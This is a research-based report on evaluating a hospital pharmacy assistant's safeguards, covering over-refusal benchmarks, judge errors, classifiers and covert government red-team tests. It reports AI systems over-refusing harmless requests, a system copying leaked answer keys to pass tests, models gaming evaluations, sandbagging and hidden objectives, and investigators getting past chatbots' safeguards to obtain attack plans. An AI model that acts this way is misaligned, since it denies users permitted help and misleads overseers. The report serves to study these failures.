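XSTest is close to saturated, so it no longer separates good models from better ones. The lowest refusal rate, 0.4%, is one refusal, and the highest, 2.8%, is seven. The models still differ clearly on FalseReject, a newer set of 1,187 harmless prompts. Every model in the table would meet the pharmacy's 3% limit on XSTest and exceed it on FalseReject, so the limit is meaningful only if the certificate names the test set. None of these figures estimates the refusal rate in live traffic, because the sets favour prompts that invite refusal.

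The low XSTest scores may reflect real progress, since the same models also do well on other old test sets. But XSTest is public, so developers can train on it. Lu, Xu and colleagues openly used all 250 of its safe prompts to teach small models to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, though nothing shows that the companies in the table did the same. Some of the refusals behind the high FalseReject scores may be justified, because Jordan accepted that set's own labels.

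A battery can also be too easy if its prompts ask only for explanations. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that a model had refused in some runs and answered in others. When these were rewritten to ask only for an explanation of the same topic, 263 of them got no refusals in four more runs. If the pharmacy's 500 questions all begin with "explain", the assistant will look more helpful than it is. The battery should include requests to draft a dosing schedule or write a protocol.

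Most false refusals seem to be stable, so a pharmacist who repeats a refused question will usually be refused again. When Jordan sent the refused prompts four more times, excluding those from the harmful sets, between 2% and 15% of them got mixed verdicts, depending on the model. Under a looser rule for cases where the judges disagreed, the range was 22% to 34%.

### Where the configuration stops a request

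Jordan separates three layers at which a request can fail: first the provider's classifier, which can act before or during the model's answer; then the model, which can write a refusal; and finally an output filter.

On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The classifier caused nearly three quarters of the refusals a user would have seen. Counting only written refusals would make Opus 5 the least restrictive of the six models on this set, but including the blocks puts its refusal rate close to GPT-5 mini's.

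The same classifier also provides much of the protection. On HarmBench, it raised Opus 5's refusal rate for harmful requests from 59.7% to 94.3%. Across all ten sets, it blocked 794 prompts, 517 of which were labelled harmless. The other providers' classifiers blocked prompts much less often (146 times for GPT-5.6 Sol), and output filters acted only four times in the whole experiment.

Jordan used the error codes and stop reasons that providers return with each reply to identify which layer had refused. The hospital should record these during Gate 3, because the remedy depends on the layer. The hospital can loosen its own filters and rewrite its system prompt, but it doesn't control the provider's classifier.

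Rewriting the system prompt may achieve little in that case. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of their biology prompts. The overall refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by 27 to 87 points. They think Anthropic's refusals come largely from a fixed policy in its service, since 99.8% of them cited safety policy. On harmless prompts alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate varied somewhat more, from 41.7% to 61.7%.

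### Why a plain refusal rate misranks models

RefusalBench, the biology benchmark, shows the problem with using a single refusal rate to measure safety. (It is unrelated to a 2025 benchmark of the same name, which deals with answers based on documents.) Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group request the same task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the target is harmless in one, borderline in another and dual-use in the third. Another 15 prompts openly ask for harmful work and serve as controls that every model should refuse. In May 2026, 19 models responded to each prompt five times.

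To measure how well a model separates good requests from bad ones, they used Youden's $J$:

$$J = H - F$$

As before, $H$ and $F$ are the shares of unsafe and safe requests that the model refuses. $J$ is 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing, and 1 for a model that refuses every unsafe request and no safe ones. The table gives $J$ twice, first with the dual-use prompts as the unsafe requests and then with the 15 controls.

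| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | Controls refused | $J$ (dual-use) | $J$ (controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
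| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, but this doesn't show that it was the most careful model, because it refused harmless tasks almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but separated harmless from dual-use tasks better than any other model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 both had low overall refusal rates and few false refusals, but Gemini refused nearly all the controls and Llama refused almost none.

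Weidener and colleagues prefer the first version of $J$ because telling two similar tasks apart is harder than spotting an obviously dangerous one. For Gate 3 the second version seems fairer. The dual-use prompts describe research that could be legitimate, so it isn't clear that Gemini was wrong to help with most of them, whereas hardly anyone would dispute that a model should refuse the controls. But there are only 15 controls, so even a model that refused them all could, by the bound for a clean run, fail on up to 18% of such requests.

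An update can also worsen results at one gate without improving them at another. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless tasks and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, but both refused every dual-use prompt. An operator who reran only the harmful prompts after switching models would have seen no change.

### Partial answers and the labelling rule

Suppose a pharmacist asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a child of a given weight. The assistant replies that this depends on many factors and that she should consult a specialist. It hasn't refused, but it has given her no useful information.

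Kim and Kim call partial refusals and overcautious answers pseudo-compliance, and their automatic judge does not accept them as real answers. Its labels matched human labels well, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Jordan labels replies as complied, partial, refused, or only asking the user for missing details. An offer to do a different task counts as a refusal. A correction can count as an answer, such as telling a user who asks what ratio of lemon juice cures cancer that none does. The refusal rates in the August comparison leave out partial answers, so more users may have failed to get what they asked for than those rates suggest.

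Searching for stock refusal phrases is less accurate than using either judge. Across all ten sets, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It underestimated Opus 5's rate, at 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because that model refuses in a more conversational tone. The judges also made mistakes. A person who labelled 100 mostly difficult replies disagreed with them on eight, seven of which were real answers that the judges had marked as declined.

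Weidener and colleagues place each response on a five-step scale: full answer, partial answer, indirect refusal (which deflects or changes the task), direct refusal, and non-response. The overall refusal rate is 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals count, and 47.3% if partial answers and non-responses count too. On the harmless prompts, the ones that matter for Gate 3, the broader count raises the rate from 20% to 38%.

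The paper uses two definitions of refusal. Its methods section counts direct refusals and empty responses, while its results count direct and indirect refusals. The overall rate is 30.4% under the first definition and 30.2% under the second, but GPT-5.4 Mini's rate on dual-use prompts rises from 31.0% to 42.1% because it deflects so often.

The pharmacy's example certificate recorded 11 refusals in 500 questions. If another 14 answers left out the dose the pharmacist asked for, counting them as refusals would raise the refusal rate from 2.2% to 5.0%, and the assistant would fail. For the hospital's purpose, an answer without the requested fact should probably count as a refusal.

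### How strong the trade-off is

Stricter systems tend to refuse more harmless requests, but the link is fairly loose. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and scored each model from 0 to 100 in nine areas. A high over-refusal score means that the model answers most harmless prompts. This score correlated at −0.39 with jailbreak resistance (95% interval −0.54 to −0.20) and at −0.22 with safety alignment, which measures how models handle harmful content. Jailbreak resistance therefore accounts for only about 15% of the variation in over-refusal scores (0.39 squared).

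There are several exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 99.3 for safety alignment but 67.2 for over-refusal, so it failed about a third of the over-refusal tests. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored almost the same for safety (99.0) but higher for over-refusal (86.3). GPT-5 mini did well on both jailbreaks (90.2) and over-refusal (87.9), while Gemma 2 27B did rather poorly on both (67.0 and 73.8).

A correlation across models can't tell the hospital what will happen if it makes one system stricter. Training experiments come closer. Lu, Xu and colleagues trained three small models to refuse harmful prompts and found that refusals of harmless-sounding prompts rose in step. In two of the models, refusals of harmful prompts passed 90%, while more than 20% of the harmless-sounding prompts also drew refusals. They explain this with a result about how training on one prompt spreads to others:

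$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here $x$ is a harmful prompt used in training, $x'$ is any other prompt, and $K$ measures how similar the two are to the model during training. If "kill a python process" is very similar by this measure to a request to kill somebody, training the model to refuse the harmful request also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless one.

Better training can weaken that link. When Kim and Kim removed the stock apology from the training data, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered rose from 39% to 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The model was small and had only light safety training, so the size of the gain may not carry over to commercial systems.

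### What a low false-refusal rate can hide

Suppose 20 of the pharmacy's 500 questions come from the hospital's poisons specialist, and the assistant refuses 12 of those and 3 of the other 480. It passes because Gate 3 allows up to 15 refusals, even though it refuses most of the specialist's questions.

Measured refusal rates can differ just as much between groups of requests. On harmless proteins, the four Anthropic models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused 10.1% of tasks that involved predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of tasks that involved designing an enzyme, so their average of 43.8% is a poor estimate for either kind of task. The pattern also varies between companies. When borderline and dual-use targets are included, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests to write data-analysis scripts, while the Anthropic models refused such requests less often than most design tasks.

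Deniz and colleagues found an average gap of 41.1 points between a model's best and worst category within each over-refusal test. Part of that gap is due to chance, because some categories are small. Their version of XSTest has 18 categories of 25 prompts each. A model with a true score of 80% in every category would still typically show a gap of almost 30 points. An operator who wants to know the false-refusal rate for a particular group therefore needs enough questions from that group. To show that the rate is under 3% for the poisons specialist alone, the operator would need the assistant to answer about 100 of the specialist's questions without refusing any.

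Gate 3 can also pass bad answers, because it counts only refusals. The 14 models in *TenetBench* refused 34 of the 3,906 legitimate twins, and no model refused more than 8 of its 279, so all of them would have met the pharmacy's 3% mark. Yet the judge marked 669 of the answers, about one in six, as violations of professional ethics. Some of those verdicts may be wrong, but a refusal count would have missed the real violations. A pharmacist should therefore read a sample of the answers that passed and check whether the doses are right.

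## Errors in the tests themselves

A pharmacist who reads the test answers will probably find that the judge mislabelled some of them. A few wrong labels hardly matter when a system refuses 60% of requests, but they can change the result when the pass mark is 1% or 3%.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

In Gate 2, the judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. If the true attack success rate is $p$, the judge will on average report a rate of

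$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

The first term is the harmful answers that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $p$ gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

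If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, an observed attack success rate of 2% implies a true rate of about 1.3%. An observed rate of 1% is consistent with a true rate of zero, because false alarms alone would produce it. Specificity matters most when failures are rare. If it were 98%, false alarms could account for the entire observed 2%.

These figures are realistic for an automatic detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude rates the safety of its own conversations. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. But these results are measured against another classifier, not against people's judgments. If the hospital put the paper's figures into the formula, it would get the rate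 that the stronger classifier would have reported, including that classifier's mistakes.

Timm and colleagues checked their jailbreak judge against human labels, and the errors they found give it a sensitivity of 76.4% and a specificity of 97.7%. At those rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests before its measured success rate reached 75%, the threshold for a universal jailbreak.

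The correction is only as accurate as its estimates. If the hospital checks the judge on 100 harmless answers and finds one false alarm, the 95% interval for specificity runs from 94.6% to almost 100%. An observed rate of 2% could then mean a true rate between zero and about 2.5%, before accounting for sampling error in the observed rate.

The judge flagged none of the pharmacy's 300 adversarial answers, so it raised no false alarms, but it may have missed harmful answers. If its sensitivity is 80%, the upper bound rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. People could read all 300 answers. For a search of 50,000 attempts, they could read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. If they found nothing harmful in a sample of 1,000 unflagged answers, at most about 0.3% of all unflagged answers would be harmful, with 95% confidence.

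### What the judge counts as harmful

Two judges can disagree about the same reply because their instructions differ. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) both use HarmBench, the public set of harmful requests. *Safety Mid-Training* instructs its judge that a reply which stays too vague does not comply, while *Safety Direction Adapter* instructs its judge to record a successful attack if the model "does not clearly refuse". If 5% of a system's replies were too vague to comply but did not clearly refuse, the two judges' attack success rates would differ by 5 percentage points.

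A certificate that names one judge may also be incomplete if a backup model supplied some of the scores. In one experiment in *REACT* (2026), a study of how to control a model's reasoning, a backup supplied 595 of the 6,300 scores. *REACT* discloses that number and the backup's version, and a certificate should do the same.

Some tests can avoid the problem by using a language model only where they need one. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) uses a judge for three kinds of violation that depend on wording. The judge comes from outside the eight model families under test, because models tend to favour their own output. For everything else, the paper applies fixed numerical limits directly to the system's actions. The pharmacy could similarly check doses against a reference table.

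### Failures in systems that relied on judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) lists eleven kinds of failure in several systems that rewrote their own instructions to earn a higher score from a judge. Wahi, an engineer, drew most of them from reviewing contracts and some from rating code quality.

One contract-review system passed all 47 of its test cases by copying the expected answers from files left over from earlier runs. Without access to those files, it passed 68.1%. The perfect score aroused suspicion only because one case had a faulty answer key, which required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, something a real review would not do. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

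Some current models exploit gaps in scoring far more often than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports Gray Swan's results from 25 scenarios, with rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those scenarios measure cheating on tasks, so they don't show how often a model would trick a judge of refusals.

In another of Wahi's cases, an automatic editor replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the software couldn't read, so the software gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. The average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the broken version.

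The same thing could happen at Gate 2 if the software records an unreadable verdict as "harmless", because a judge that has stopped working would then give the assistant a perfect result. The hospital can guard against this by mixing in 50 answers it knows to be harmful. A working judge with a sensitivity of 80% would flag about 40 of them.

Wahi also tried to improve the judge of code quality. Four rounds of changes to its instructions did not increase exact agreement with the reference scores. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Agreement had reached 80% on the 15 code directories used for tuning, so the hospital should measure its judge on answers that were not used to tune it.

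The agreement figures are weak evidence about judges of refusals, because it is usually easier to tell whether a model refused than to rate code from 1 to 5. People had also scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to their scores rated the other 39. The leaked answers and the default score are more worrying for certification, because errors like these can occur in a test of any subject.

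### What refusal rates and single prompts miss

Even a judge that makes no errors will give a misleading result if the test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) says a safety test should measure whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. The paper includes well-meant requests that could lead to accidental harm, such as asking for the appropriate dose of a drug. Accidental harm of this kind is probably the most common serious risk for a pharmacy.

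Refusal rates are a poor way to answer that question. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the paper's example of conversations about suicide, in which a model that refuses every such question could score well on a refusal test without supporting a person in crisis or directing them to human help. If a nurse told the pharmacy's assistant that she was thinking of taking an overdose, Gate 2 would count a flat refusal as a success. For prompts like this, the hospital should write down before the test what a good answer must contain.

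Anthropic's other main criticism is of tests that send only one prompt. In the paper's example, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard describes it, a user says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but the whole conversation shows that he is preparing a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to each answer. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

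These recommendations come from a developer's own experience, but a comparison by Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, supports the point about single prompts. Cisco tested 15 commercial models. Attacks with a single prompt succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several turns succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. The models also ranked differently under the two kinds of attack, so the hospital couldn't estimate one rate by multiplying the other by a fixed factor.

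Longer conversations fail more often partly because each extra turn is another chance to fail. A certificate therefore has to specify whether its rates are per prompt or per conversation.

Simulated conversations also make two configurations harder to compare, because the simulated user reacts to what the assistant says and so gives each configuration a somewhat different test. To detect a given change, the hospital would need more simulated conversations than fixed prompts. It could keep the fixed list of prompts for checking updates and use simulated conversations before a release.

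### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic conversation may contain clues that it is a test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes one possible consequence, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability.

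The evidence that models sometimes recognise tests is much better than the evidence on how this affects refusals. Business Standard's account gives no refusal rates. If a model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, it will look safer in Gate 2 and less helpful in Gate 3 than it is in real use.

Some studies check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, does this with a classifier. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and some providers don't return the reasoning at all. Comparing the refusal rates of suspicious and unsuspicious runs would also mislead, because a blatantly harmful request is likely to cause both suspicion and refusal.

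An experiment would have to keep each request the same and change only the signs that it is a test. The hospital could send 200 forbidden requests twice, once on their own and once in the middle of a typical staff conversation. If 13 refusals turned into answers in the realistic version and one answer turned into a refusal, the refusal rate would fall by 6 points, with a 90% interval of about 3 to 9 points.

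That drop would show that the bare prompts overstate how often the assistant refuses in such conversations. It wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the test, because the surrounding conversation might have made the harmful request harder to spot. To separate the two explanations, the hospital could keep the conversation and add only a cue that it is a test, such as a user name typical of testers.

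### Claims that need evidence from inside the model

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that observing a model's behaviour can't establish that it has no hidden objective. A model that recognises a test could hide such an objective, and its test record would then be the same as that of a model that never had one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the argument precise:

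$$\frac{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{none} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{hidden})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{none})} \times \frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{none})}$$

The last fraction is the odds of a hidden objective before testing. If the model conceals the objective perfectly, a clean record is equally likely with or without it, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same however many tests the model passes. *nostalgebraist's shortform* raised the same objection to the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. It argued that a company that wrongly believed it had tested a deceptive model properly might have published much the same document. The post adds that Claude 4 Opus probably isn't deceptive, but that little of this confidence comes from the card.

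Perfect concealment is a strong assumption. A model that revealed its hidden objective in one test out of 100 would get through 300 independent tests without revealing it only 5% of the time, so a clean record would cut the odds of such an objective about twentyfold. Behavioural tests are therefore useful against clumsy concealment, if the testers would notice a slip, but much less useful against a model that is careful whenever a situation looks like a test.

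Seth and Sankarapu complain that governments ask for proof of such properties anyway. For each of 21 laws, frameworks and recommendations, they compared the access needed to produce the accepted evidence with the access that outside testers normally get. They discuss seven of these in detail, and in none was the normal access enough for every claim. They rated California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, worst because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would take access that outside testers don't yet have. These ratings depend partly on Seth and Sankarapu's judgement of what access testers should be able to expect.

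They propose that legal texts limit the weight of behavioural evidence, and that companies let outside testers examine a model's internals before release. They name three kinds of evidence:

- linear probes of the model's internal activations
- activation patching, in which researchers replace some internal values during a run and see whether the output changes
- comparisons of the model before and after training

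The cited results are encouraging. In one study, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with 1% false positives. In a blind exercise, teams with tools to examine the model's internals were better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the data.

But a probe makes the same two kinds of mistake as any other judge. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 97% of deceptive responses with 1% false positives would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. A probe also learns from labelled examples, so it may miss a form of deception that resembles none of them. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods can't yet close the gap on their own. Internal evidence can therefore make a hidden objective less likely, but it can't rule one out.

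They also accept that behavioural tests are sufficient for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias or robustness or the presence of an ability. Most of what the pharmacy wants to certify is of this kind:

| Claim about the pharmacy's assistant | Can behavioural tests support it? |
|---|---|
| A particular attack works on it | Yes, one confirmed success is enough |
| It gave no harmful answers to 300 named prompts | Yes, if people have checked the judge's labels |
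| It refuses under 3% of questions like those its staff ask | Yes, with a large enough random sample |
| It behaves in real use as it does in tests | In part, with realistic tests and records of real use |
| It has no hidden objective | No, and internal evidence may not settle it either |

Of the claims a hospital can't avoid making, the one about real use is the hardest to support. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. The hospital can leave claims about hidden objectives out of its certificate, since it normally has no access to the internals of a commercial model.

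### Why outsiders often can't repeat a test

Outsiders could catch many of these errors if they could run the tests themselves. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers who claim that a model refuses harmful prompts typically withhold the prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the pass mark. Companies that report on a red team's work almost never publish the protocol or explain the danger threshold. The paper also cites a 2025 transparency index in which companies averaged 40 out of 100, and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its test data overlapped with its training data. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model was trained on the test questions.

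Keeping a test battery secret stops developers from training on it and attackers from copying jailbreaks that work, but it also hides the battery's mistakes. One of Wahi's test cases treated a full stop as a violation, which only someone who could read the cases could have discovered. Both papers printed the instructions for the HarmBench judges, and without those instructions readers could not see that the two judges treat vague replies differently.

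Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, publish their test materials unless doing so would create a real risk. In that case, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the materials. If even that were too dangerous, the authors could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. The same rule would suit certificates, because it limits what a result can be used to claim when fewer people can check it.

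In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it has begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it can't make everything public, since some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR's access could expose errors that no reader of a public report would find, but it depends on Anthropic's consent, and outsiders without the same access can't repeat METR's work. NPR also reports concerns about unequal power and conflicts of interest between evaluators and the companies they assess.

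A hospital could check its own secret battery at little cost by having an independent pharmacist review 100 randomly chosen prompts and their labels. If she found no faulty labels, the hospital could say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the battery's labels were faulty.

Publishing the judge's instructions is riskier, because a developer could tune the assistant's wording to them. In one of Wahi's systems, adding phrases that the judge scored highly raised the score for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving the work. The hospital could keep the instructions and prompts secret until it retires the battery, and publish a cryptographic hash of the files before testing starts. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it would almost certainly change if even one character of the file did. Once the hospital released the files, anyone could use the hash to confirm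 that they were the ones used, and run the test again.

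## What deployed systems show after release

Every run of the pharmacy's tests uses the mix of prompts that the hospital chose, 300 adversarial and 500 legitimate. Live use shows how often staff actually make each kind of request, and nearly all of their requests will be legitimate.

Testers stop when their hours run out, but after release someone who wants to steal controlled drugs can try to get past the assistant's safeguards every night for a month. Staff will also use the assistant in ways nobody planned, such as pasting in a three-page discharge letter and asking for a summary. A filter that the hospital tested on one-sentence questions may react differently to a long letter that mentions an overdose in passing.

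### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest.

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

About 98% of the blocks are mistakes. The filter makes the right decision on 99.5% of harmless requests, but there are about 10,000 of those for every harmful one, so even a small error rate produces far more wrong blocks than right ones. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the share of blocks that are mistakes is

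$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + s\pi}$$

This problem doesn't show up on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With 1,000 of each, the same filter would block 950 harmful prompts and 5 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its blocks would be correct. A developer could truthfully report that figure, but an operator who expected the same in live use would be badly wrong.

For at least half of the filter's blocks in live use to be correct, it could block no more than about one in 10,500 harmless requests. To show a rate that low with a test battery, a tester would need to run about 31,500 harmless prompts without a single block.

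How much the mistakes matter depends on what a block does. If the 95 harmful requests sought help with a weapon, making 5,000 people rephrase a question may be justified. Suspending an account after one block would be much harder to justify, since nearly all the suspended users would be innocent. Waiting for a second block gives them limited protection, because false refusals tend to recur and a pharmacist who repeats a legitimate question can easily collect several blocks.

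### What Anthropic measured on live traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates on real traffic for its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written description of harmful and permissible content. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used it to generate artificial training examples, and added large pools of harmless text to limit false alarms. The resulting pair of input and output filters refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by 23%.

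*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the version that followed in January 2026. It scores each answer together with its prompt, because an answer can look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the question. Its inexpensive first check is a linear probe on the model's internal activations. The second classifier is built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and for exchanges that the probe sends on to it, the system combines the two scores:

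$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system flagged 0.05% of queries sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It flagged fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe sent on.

Much of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% seems to come from something other than the new design. Anthropic also built a later version of the older design and compared it with three newer systems. In this table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

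| System | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 28 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier (final system) | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

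The rebuilt older design already refused only 0.073%. Its makers had set the thresholds to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an operator can get almost any refusal rate by moving a threshold. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it, and its clearest advantage is its lower cost. Finding only one serious vulnerability in it is encouraging but weak evidence that it protects better. If attempts were independent, a system as vulnerable as the rebuilt older design would have about a 12% chance of showing at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

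The 0.05% also includes requests that the system was right to flag, so it shows only that wrong flags made up at most 0.05% of traffic and is not a false-refusal rate. At that rate, the system flags 500 requests in a million. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful requests. If 10 of the million requests were harmful, about 98% of the flags would be mistakes. If 500 were harmful, only 5% of the flags would be mistakes.

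Some users can be flagged much more often than the average across all traffic. Anthropic found that its probe, when tested separately, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. If 1% of traffic came from working biologists and chemists, and all 500 flags were on their requests, the system would have flagged 5% of those requests. December may also be an unusual month for these scientists, because many universities close for part of it.

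Rates from real traffic are a useful check on rates from test sets. Anthropic's classifier blocked about 10% of the public test prompts that Jordan sent to Claude Opus 5, about 200 times the share flagged on Sonnet 4.5's traffic. The model and classifier also differed, so the alarming prompts in the test sets may not explain the whole gap. Even real conversations from another service, such as those in WildChat, can be a poor guide. The single classifier for prompt and answer was set to block 0.1% of WildChat, but it blocked only 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

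### Logging decisions without enforcing them

Anthropic measured its 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment, meaning that it ran the new filter on live requests and logged what the filter would have blocked. The existing safeguards still decided what users saw.

The pharmacy could do the same before adopting a stricter filter. If staff asked 8,000 questions in four weeks and the new filter would have blocked 160 of them, a pharmacist could read all 160 and count the legitimate ones. This would show how often the filter would block legitimate questions from the hospital's own staff, without refusing anyone in the meantime. The hospital could also compare the old and new filters on the same questions, so a difference between them couldn't come from a busier week or a new group of users.

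Shadow testing works best for operators with a lot of traffic. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, the hospital's 8,000 questions would produce about four flags, too few for a precise estimate. But shadow testing would reveal a problem large enough to breach the pharmacy's 3% mark within days.

The method can't show how people respond to a block, because nobody is blocked while it runs. Once the hospital enforces the new filter, a nurse who is blocked might reword her question three times and trigger three more blocks, which would push the block rate above the shadow figure. If she stopped asking instead, the log would lack the questions she would otherwise have asked.

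A shadow filter also doesn't refuse any requests, so attackers have no reason to change their approach. A low flag rate in a shadow test is therefore no evidence that the filter would withstand deliberate evasion. Anthropic measured resistance to evasion separately, using paid red-teamers.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

Outsiders can test a deployed system without warning its developer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, did this in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports one test per platform. In two tests, investigators sought help with a mass-casualty attack using an explosive device. In the other two, they sought help with an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. They assigned the platforms to the scenarios at random, according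 to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that both platforms in the explosives scenario refused at first but later produced what the investigators asked for. One platform in the grid scenario refused to explain how to acquire materials, then explained it.

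The investigators got past the safeguards on all four platforms and had an attack plan from each in less than 12 hours. The answers included targets, locations, timing and methods. GAO checked them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but didn't test every instruction. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO judged the plans "largely viable", although some maps were inaccurate, some answers overlooked physical barriers and one proposed date didn't match any scheduled event.

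One success proves that a product could be made to help with such a plan at the time, but it is very little evidence of how often this would happen. If the four tests were a random sample of many similar attempts, four successes out of four would give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 47% on the success rate, so the same investigators might still fail about half the time. For any one platform, which was tested only once, the lower bound is 5%.

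MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons between platforms. GAO also didn't disclose which platform gave which answers. The results therefore can't help a hospital choose between the four products.

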